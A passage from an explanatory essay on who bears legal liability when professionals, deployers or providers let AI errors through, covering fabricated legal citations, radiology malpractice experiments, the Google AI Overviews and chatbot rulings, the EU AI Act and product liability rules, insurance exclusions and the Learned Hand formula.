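The ruling gives firms a reason to adopt review policies and train their staff, which may prevent some errors. But the policy did not prevent the error in this case, and its main effect was to leave the individual with the whole penalty. Courts also don't accept every policy. Judge Robinson considered the Kansas lawyers' ban on AI inadequate because it came with no training, enforcement or method of verification. The ban also could not stop an outside lawyer from using AI on a brief that the firm's own lawyers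 would sign.

### Rules that require a certificate

Some courts now ask filers to state explicitly that their citations are real. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library.

Other orders apply to a single person. In April 2025 Vice Chancellor Will required a self-represented litigant to attach a sworn statement to any filing he prepared with generative AI, according to Law360's *Vice Chancellor Warns Plaintiff Over AI-Generated Filings*. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a magistrate judge's order requiring another litigant to name the AI tool, highlight the passages it produced and confirm that they are accurate.

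Such a certificate adds little to a lawyer's legal duty, since a lawyer's signature already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. It may still help by reminding lawyers to make a particular check just before they file. People without a lawyer, who account for most of the recorded cases, may first learn of the problem from the certificate.

The value of a certificate depends on what the signer has to confirm. In the Kansas case, Judge Robinson listed eleven faulty uses of authority in the main brief, only one of which involved a nonexistent case. Most of the others attributed invented quotations to real cases or cited real cases for points they did not support. A lawyer who confirmed only that every case existed would have missed most of the errors.

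A lawyer can also sign a false certificate in good faith. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm who admitted that nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings. The lawyer who had used the AI wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Even tools that do search legal databases can invent material. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, although newer versions may do better.

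### The standard of care in medicine

A patient can sue a doctor over a negligent diagnosis. The court then compares the doctor's conduct with the standard of care. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes the standard for radiologists as the knowledge, skill and judgment expected of a reasonably prudent radiologist in similar circumstances. A wrong diagnosis is not automatically negligent, because a prudent radiologist would miss some abnormalities too.

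American law generally holds physicians to the same standard of care whether or not they used AI. Hospitals may share the liability, while software companies have usually faced little legal risk.

A patient can use an AI's output against a doctor who followed it or one who overruled it. If the system misses a brain bleed and the doctor agrees with it, the patient can argue that a careful doctor would have seen the bleed. If the doctor overrules a system that found the bleed, the patient can argue that the doctor ignored a warning. Both arguments may be reasonable on the facts, but the doctor must choose before knowing whether the system is right, and it is not yet clear how much weight a prudent doctor would give its output.

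### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how lay people respond to these situations by asking 1,334 of them to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

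The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The first did not mention AI. In two versions the AI had also missed the abnormality, and one of these gave the AI's error rate as a false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. In the other two the AI had found the abnormality, and one of these gave the error rate as a false discovery rate, the share of its positive findings that are wrong.

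In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it, although the radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same each time. Overall, participants judged radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right.

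Some of this difference is reasonable, because a radiologist who sees a warning has more reason to look again than one who does not. The strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are right, since a radiologist who overrules a system with many false alarms will usually be correct. Jurors need the error rate to judge this, and they were more lenient towards the radiologist when they knew it.

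Seeing the AI's false omission rate also reduced support for the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, from one half to about one third of participants. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the cases where the radiologist disagreed with the AI better than this one, where they agreed. Here, participants may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if an AI that rarely misses bleeds had missed it. The reported results do not show which explanation is right.

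*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in Nature Health in March 2026, reports a follow-up experiment on whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly marked the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

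For half of the participants, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. For the rest, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it. After the single read, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double read. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, but with so few participants the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

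The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed the radiologist in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result may remove most of the extra blame. Jurors were more forgiving even though the radiologist in this story looked twice and missed the bleed both times, so the result does not show that a double read catches more bleeds.

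### What these experiments say about real juries

Researchers use invented cases partly because real ones are hard to study. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice claims settle privately and that the rest can take years. Real cases also differ in many ways at once, while in an experiment researchers can change one fact and keep everything else the same. These results are therefore good evidence that the AI's finding and the radiologist's routine can affect how lay people assign blame.

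The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often a radiologist would lose in court. Participants read a short summary and gave their own opinions. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and must reach a verdict together. An expert might explain why the bleed was hard to see or point to the exact place where it was obvious, and either could matter more than the AI's result. The experiments also leave out insurers and hospitals, whose decisions to settle may determine what happens to most doctors.

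Doctors may change their behaviour anyway if they believe jurors think this way. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". A radiologist might therefore order another scan for a finding they believe is false, and the patient would bear the worry and some of the cost. The concern is plausible, but neither experiment measured what radiologists do.

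### Should professionals always answer for what they sign?

A simple rule would make professionals answer for everything they sign, whatever tool they used. Everyone would know in advance who is accountable, and the signer would have a reason to check. Others rely on the signature too. A judge who receives a brief from a local lawyer assumes that someone familiar with the court's rules takes responsibility for it, and an opponent should not have to pay to discover that the cases it cites are fake.

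The rule suits citations well because they are practical to check. Hicks describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that looks up a citation and shows whether the case exists, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. The limited subscription in Mata would be a poor excuse today. Finding a misused case takes longer, but the lawyers who signed the Kansas brief could have done it, since the opposing lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table with their reply.

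A heavy workload is not much of an excuse for approving a wrong AI output. A lawyer at a small firm told the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware that he used language models to ease his workload. The court replied, quoting an appeals court, that lawyers who use AI must still "strictly adhere to all rules of professional conduct". This seems right for someone who can take on less work or ask for an extension, but less so for an employee whose manager sets the deadline.

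The rule is harder to defend in radiology. A radiologist cannot look up whether a scan contains a bleed, and has to check the AI's answer with the same skill used to make the original diagnosis. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Punishing every such error would mean punishing competent people for ordinary performance.

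Neither Rule 11 nor the standard of care goes that far, since both require only reasonable conduct. But it is hard to judge after the event what was reasonable. Jurors in a missed-bleed case know that the bleed was there and that the patient was harmed, which can make the bleed seem easier to spot than it was.

There is also little evidence that punishment makes people check more carefully. By one count, other courts had cited Mata 289 times by June 2026, yet lawyers continued to file invented cases. Charlotin attributes the recent decline in such filings mostly to better technology. There might have been many more without the sanctions, but nobody can observe that. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who read that they bore full responsibility were no more accurate than those who did not.

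The fines may be too small to deter lawyers from skipping the check. If checking a brief takes two hours at $200 an hour, a lawyer saves $400 by skipping it. With a $5,000 fine, skipping the check loses money on average only if the chance of being fined is above 8%. Public embarrassment, a disciplinary record and the loss of a client probably deter lawyers more than the fine does.

A more defensible rule would hold signers answerable for the checks that a reasonable person could have made with the same time, access and authority. Most of the sanctioned lawyers would still be at fault, including those who signed briefs they had not read. The junior lawyer in the Kansas case could have looked up the cases, but he had little authority to challenge the senior lawyer's work. Judge Robinson did not fine him and ordered the head of his firm to change how the firm checks its filings, which seems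 better than fining him for following instructions.

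## When does the company that built or deployed the system have to answer?

The lawyer who signed the memo with the false citation may not be the only one who has to pay. The client can sue the law firm, which deployed the AI system, and the firm or the client might try to recover money from the provider. A company facing such a claim tends to reply that everyone knows AI makes mistakes and that the user could have checked.

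Several courts and one tribunal have considered versions of this defence since 2024, and most have rejected it. But most of the cases concerned members of the public reading a website, not employees whose job was to review the output.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google shows with its search results. In January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publisher, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers on how to respond. The software had apparently confused the publisher with other businesses. The first source the overview cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention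 the publisher.

The publisher complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the publisher used an online form instead. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. By then, a similar overview had appeared, on 10 February.

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts usually treat a search engine as an indirect contributor to what other websites publish, so its operator has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly responsible because they considered the overview Google's own statement. The overview used its own wording and structure, and it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms,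 and it could have compared the overview with its sources.

Earlier courts had spared search engines a general duty to check their results because the internet would be unusable without search. The judges also reasoned that an overview does not need the same protection, because it is a convenience and people can find their way around the internet with ordinary links. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this the most distinctive part of their reasoning.

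Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I accepted that this might be true, but held that people generally remain liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. A newspaper is liable for a front-page headline that makes sense by itself, although the reader could turn to the article inside. The overview also made sense by itself, and it gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link themselves.

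That last point applies to many workplace tools. A provider that advertises the hours its product saves is in a weak position to argue later that a careful user would have redone the work.

Despite the ruling, a provider could argue that a prominent warning beside every answer gave its users a reason to check. Also, the injured party in Munich was the publisher, which had no way to check what strangers were reading about it, and no warning to them would have protected it. A client who receives a bad memo is in a somewhat similar position, but the law firm is not, because it chose the tool and assigned someone to review the output.

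The court also granted only an interim injunction, which under German law does not require proof that Google was at fault, though a claim for damages normally would. In June, Google was set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), but no appeal decision seems to have followed by early December. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Google says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, but in this case none of the cited pages contained the damaging link between the companies.

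### A different view in Berlin

Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich position and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reached similar results under different laws. But on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich decision, a regional court in Berlin rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The judges reasoned that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, and that the operator merely supplies the technical framework.

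The two cases involved different legal claims, so both results could stand. The disagreement about what an ordinary reader understands is harder to reconcile, and it affects any provider that relies on its users' caution.

Grünecker suggests that the Munich ruling may have most of its practical effect after someone reports a false statement, when the operator may have to compare it with the sources even if the violation isn't obvious. This is much less demanding than checking every answer in advance. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The figure is too high if some searches produce no summary, but even a hundredth of it would be far more than people could review before publication.

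### Chatbots that misinform customers

A company that deploys a chatbot also has to answer for what the chatbot tells customers. The best-known example is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking flights to attend a grandmother's funeral. The airline's chatbot said customers could request the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, so Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a refund after travelling. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

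According to Pinsent Masons, the airline argued that the chatbot's message had included a link to the correct information. It also argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. The damages were C$650.88, according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

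Although the right answer was one click away, the tribunal held that a customer cannot be expected to check one part of a company's website against another, as the American Bar Association's Business Law Today explains. Judges have punished American lawyers for skipping a similarly quick check, but a lawyer who signs a brief, unlike an airline passenger, has promised the court a reasonable inquiry.

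Moffatt is less of a landmark in AI law than people often claim. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* says it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Whether it did may matter little, because the tribunal's reasoning applied equally to a chatbot and an ordinary web page.

A German case from 2026 involved a chatbot that did use AI, and it went further into how much control a deployer has. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic treatment business whose managing directors, both doctors, are known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes. They were not, and two other specialist titles that it gave them do not exist. The judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, records four arguments for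 the business:

- The chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers did not come from any human decision.
- Nobody could establish whether the error came from the question, the training data, missing safeguards or a combination of these.
- An outside company had built the chatbot and trained it only on the business's own web texts, which contained no false titles.
- Customers know that AI makes mistakes, and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the same website.

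The judges rejected all four. The business had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it said, as it showed when it added an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist" after the complaint. It should have foreseen that patients would ask about qualifications. It also had to answer for its contractor. The judges knew of no evidence that customers generally treat chatbot answers as unverified. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and doubted that the business would have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted.

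An easy fix doesn't always show that a company could have predicted the error. This error wasn't hard to predict, since anyone testing a cosmetic surgery chatbot would probably ask whether the doctors were surgeons. The judges did not decide whether the outcome would be different if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question, and they allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

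DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as signs that judges will apply the usual liability rules to chatbots. The decisions suggest that a company that deploys a chatbot in the workplace cannot avoid an outsider's claim by blaming the software or the contractor who built it. They don't settle what the company can recover from that contractor, or what happens when an employee has approved the chatbot's answer first. Approval would probably make it harder for the company to argue that the statement was the chatbot's own.

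### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

The closest case to a person checking an AI's work comes from driving. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

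Tesla had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. It also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Lawyers for the victims did not deny that he had been careless, but they argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive and encouraged them to trust it too much.

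In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

The verdict shows that a jury can find a maker at fault even when the user ignored a clear duty to pay attention. The argument that persuaded the jurors resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, though they still put most of the blame on the driver. For office software, the equivalent argument would be that the provider knew people approve drafts without reading them but designed the approval screen as if they read them.

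A case over a false citation might well come out differently. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and this jury gave no detailed reasons. The victims were bystanders who had not agreed to any terms of use. A car is also plainly a product, and a crash causes physical injury, whereas a bad memo usually causes financial loss.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer before anything goes wrong. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

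Article 14 mainly covers how high-risk systems are designed. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and the measures must suit the risk and the setting.

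Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. This requirement is modest, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors. The article's wording may tempt some providers to do no more than print a warning about over-reliance, which does not necessarily make the system possible to oversee.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The deployer must also give those people the support they need, monitor the system and report serious incidents. An employer would seem to breach the authority requirement if it put a junior recruiter in charge of approving an AI's shortlist but let nobody below a director change it.

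These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they would probably not cover the law firm's memo tool, because the Act's high-risk category for the administration of justice concerns systems that help courts and similar bodies decide cases, not a private firm's advice to its clients.

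The Act also does not compensate people harmed by an error, though regulators can fine a company that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. LG München I found that under the Act the publisher could only complain to a regulator, and decided the case under ordinary German law.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive will matter more for some injured people. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable without proof of negligence. This includes defects the maker introduces through later updates or leaves in place by failing to supply security updates. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

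If a hospital's AI system misses a brain bleed, the radiologist agrees with it and the patient suffers permanent damage, the patient could sue the radiologist or hospital for negligence and the maker for a defective product. If the system was defective, the radiologist's failure to catch the error would not reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker might recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

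The patient would still have to show that the system was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed is not enough to show this, since even an excellent system misses some. The directive makes proof easier in several ways:

- A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence.
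- If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. A breach of Article 14 of the AI Act could support the third, so the Act may help someone obtain compensation even though it doesn't provide any itself.

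The directive would not help the client with the lease. It covers death, personal injury, some property damage and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses such as unpaid rent, and only individuals, not companies, can claim under it. Much of the harm from wrong memos, reports and spreadsheets is financial, so contracts and national negligence law will still govern it.

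A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have applied to more of these cases. It would have covered claims based on fault, including those against deployers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person with a financial loss must therefore rely on rules that differ between countries and were mostly written without AI in mind.

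### Negligence and product law in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on who pays for an AI's mistakes, so most claims depend on state law. To prove negligence, the injured person must show that a company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. A law firm that gave its lawyers neither the time nor a database to check citations could be negligent even if it had trained them. The company that provided the AI tool could be negligent if it knew the tool invented cases and took no reasonable steps to stop this.

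People can also sue under product liability law, claiming that a product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. Judges have not settled when software counts as a product. In a 2025 case about the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A false legal citation looks more like expressed content than a design defect, which could make a product claim harder. Most states also limit product claims over purely financial losses, so the client with the lease would probably do better to sue the law firm.

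In medicine, having a doctor review the system's output may protect its maker from liability. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug company generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then expected to advise the patient. The maker of a diagnostic system could argue that the same rule applies. That argument is reasonable if the warning helps the doctor make a better decision, but less convincing if the doctor is told only that the system is sometimes wrong and still cannot tell when.

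Providers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for information that someone else provides. Schneier argues that AI summaries are different because the software rewrites other people's words, much as a newspaper does. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender, but that case will not settle whether Section 230 covers AI summaries.

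Some providers of workplace tools face claims under discrimination laws. In Mobley v. Workday, a job applicant says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the software discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a provider could be directly liable for recommendations that employers asked it to make.

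Congress may change some of this with the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. In December 2026 the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The liability provision seems to fit an agent that wipes a stranger's files better than an AI-drafted memo that a lawyer approved. The bill's effect on workplaces could depend on how it treats actions that a user clicked to allow.

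### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

The provider and deployer have usually divided the risk in a contract before a case reaches court. OpenAI's terms of use for individuals, published in December 2024, required users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case", with human review where appropriate. Such a clause makes the customer responsible for checking, even if the customer has no practical way to do it.

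The same terms capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240, or less than 0.5% of a $50,000 loss. Business contracts often also base the cap on a year's fees. A large customer may negotiate a higher cap, but a small law firm will probably have to accept the standard terms or find another tool.

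An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims. The indemnities that AI providers advertise mostly concern intellectual property. For example, Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot tools, if they used the built-in safeguards. An invented case infringes nobody's copyright, so such an indemnity would not help the law firm. Some contracts require the customer to indemnify the provider if a third party sues over how the customer used the tool.

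These terms bind only the parties who agreed to them. The law firm's client never agreed to them, so the disclaimer alone does not prevent the client from suing either company. It mainly limits what the firm can recover after paying the client. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, makers cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

### Insurance exclusions for generative AI

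A firm's liability insurance may not cover harm caused by its AI. In January 2026, new standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, gave insurers a simple way to exclude it. The broadest clause removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI from a general liability policy. A narrower one applies only to the part of the policy that covers harms such as defamation. Both clauses are optional for insurers, so we cannot tell from the wording alone how many businesses have lost cover.

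General liability insurance mainly covers physical injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A business whose chatbot wrongly called someone a fraudster could lose protection under either clause. The law firm would normally claim for a bad memo under its professional liability policy, which these clauses do not change. But the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, covering claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. A firm with that exclusion in its professional policy could have no cover for the false citation.

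Broad insurance exclusions for AI may be hard to apply when AI is part of ordinary office software. If a lawyer wrote a memo without AI and then used an AI tool to correct the grammar, an insurer might still argue that the claim involved AI. The firm would then need to show what the tool had done, possibly years later.

### Who has the records

To reconstruct an error, an investigator needs the exact prompt, the model version, any documents the system retrieved and the output it displayed. Judging the reviewer fairly also requires knowing what the reviewer could see, what they opened and how long they had. The law firm may have only the final memo and a record that a lawyer clicked "approve" at 11:52. The provider may have the rest or may have deleted it.

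There are often good reasons for this. Law firms and hospitals handle confidential information, so they may ask a provider to keep their data briefly or not at all. The provider may consider its hidden instructions and safety filters trade secrets. Providers also replace their models, and the same model can answer the same prompt differently, so a firm cannot reliably recreate the error by asking again. If the client discovers the false citation after a year, much of the evidence may be gone.

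The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Providers must do the same for logs under their own control. Logs kept for only six months may be gone before a harm appears, and they may not show whether the reviewer opened a source.

In several of these cases, the injured party supplied the evidence. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In Munich, Google would not confirm that the disputed overviews had appeared, so the publisher relied on emails with copies attached and a printout of a results page. The court, LG München I, found this sufficient. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects has no screenshot because they never see the output.

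The Tesla case shows how much a missing record can matter. The company said it could not find key data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. The data showed that the car had sent a record of the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose. Most people who sue over a wrong AI output cannot recover data this way, because the system runs on the provider's machines.

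A deployer can be liable even if nobody knows why the system failed. The cosmetic treatment business in Hamm told the court that it could not establish the cause of the false answers, and lost anyway. That outcome helps its patients, who would otherwise have to explain how the chatbot works. But a deployer that later tries to recover its losses from the provider may have to prove why the system failed, using logs that the provider controls.

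## Who should bear the cost of an error that the reviewer missed?

Existing law often leaves a loss with whichever party the injured person can most easily sue, and that party may not be the one that ought to pay. Suppose the client with the lease lost $50,000 because of the false citation. The money could come from the lawyer who signed the memo, the firm that set up the review, the provider that built the tool, or a scheme that spreads the loss among them.

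All four answers have serious defenders. Judges who sanction lawyers for citing invented cases treat a signature as a promise, which people can decline to make if they are unwilling to keep it. People who would make the firm pay say it chose the tool, the reviewer and the deadline. Those who would make the provider pay say it can fix a fault once for every customer, whereas reviewers have to catch the same fault in each memo. Others prefer a shared or insured scheme because they think many parties contributed to the error and the client should not have to wait while those parties argue.

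People disagree partly about what is fair and partly about what prevents errors, and the two can conflict. Making a company pay when it did nothing wrong might prevent more errors, and a careless lawyer might deserve a penalty even if it wouldn't prevent any.

### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody deserves the blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He was writing about machines that keep learning from their surroundings, so that people can no longer fully predict or control what they do. Because responsibility requires knowledge and control, Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that sometimes no person is responsible for their behaviour.

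Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this is at least four problems with different causes:

- A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody can fairly take the blame.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own decisions to others, such as a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis.
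- A public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor's software shaped it.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Software that explains its output may help the doctor talk to the patient, but it won't make a manager care about safety. A compensation fund would pay the patient but wouldn't provide an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call excessive faith in such fixes "technical solutionism" and "legal solutionism".

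Some writers doubt that learning machines created the culpability gap, since bureaucracies have long caused harm that no single official could have prevented. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) similarly attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

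The false citation is a poor example of a culpability gap. The firm and the provider both knew that such tools sometimes invent cases, even though nobody could have predicted that this memo would contain one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that a manager who puts a car on the road, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, is open to blame for that decision. A diagnostic system that passed sensible tests and then failed in an entirely new way would be a better candidate for a real gap, though someone could still owe the patient compensation.

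### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as a remedy, an idea that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. It applies to the whole system of software, people and rules, and it has two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the relevant people. The client wants to know whether leaving the lease is safe. The firm's process tracks that reason if a doubtful citation holds up the memo until someone resolves it. If the memo goes out at noon regardless, the process tracks little besides the manager's wish for six memos. Applying the condition means listing everyone whose plans shape the system and asking which of those plans it serves.

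Under the tracing condition, for each important action of the system, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system must know enough about what it can and cannot do. The same person must also understand that they may have to answer for the action, and be able to do what their role demands. An arrangement fails this test if its managers understand the dangers but don't want to reduce them, while its drivers want to avoid accidents but lack the skill.

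Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the tracking condition with a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car in automated mode hit a pedestrian while a safety driver sat inside. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the driver had been streaming a television show and was charged with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. On a narrow view of control, the driver was responsible because she could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and Arizona's authorities share some of the blame and owe the family and the public an explanation, because Uber decided to test unfinished features on public roads and the authorities allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

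The two conditions identify more people who should answer for an error, but a court couldn't use them to decide how to divide $50,000 among those people. A firm might also satisfy the tracing condition by training one reviewer very well and changing nothing else. The conditions seem more useful before an error, for checking whether a workflow is fair to its reviewer.

### An hour to check one memo

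Lawyers have a more exact way to decide who took too little care. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to check a memo properly. At $200 an hour, the cost of checking (B) is $200. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error that costs the client $50,000, the expected loss (P × L) is $1,000, and a lawyer who skips the check is negligent. This holds even if the check would catch only 90% of the errors, because it would still prevent $900 of expected loss. But if the tool improves until only 0.2% of drafts contain such an error, P × L falls to $100 and the lawyer can reasonably skip the check. A client who receives one of the remaining bad memos still loses $50,000,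 but can't claim that the lawyer was negligent in skipping the check.

The calculation assumes that the lawyer has an hour to spend. If the manager asks at nine o'clock for six memos by noon, the lawyer has three hours for six hours of checking. The firm could have moved the deadline or assigned a second lawyer. Checking all six memos would have cost it $1,200 and prevented about $5,400 of expected loss, so by the formula the firm was negligent. The lawyer's only complete precaution was to refuse to sign some of the memos, and the burden of refusing depends on how the manager would have reacted.

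Some AI outputs are impossible for a person to check. Htin gives the example of a system that finds tumours from image patterns that no clinician can see. The burden of verifying its answer approaches infinity, so it is hard to call the clinician negligent for missing an error. The hospital, however, could have afforded precautions such as testing the system on old scans whose outcomes it already knew.

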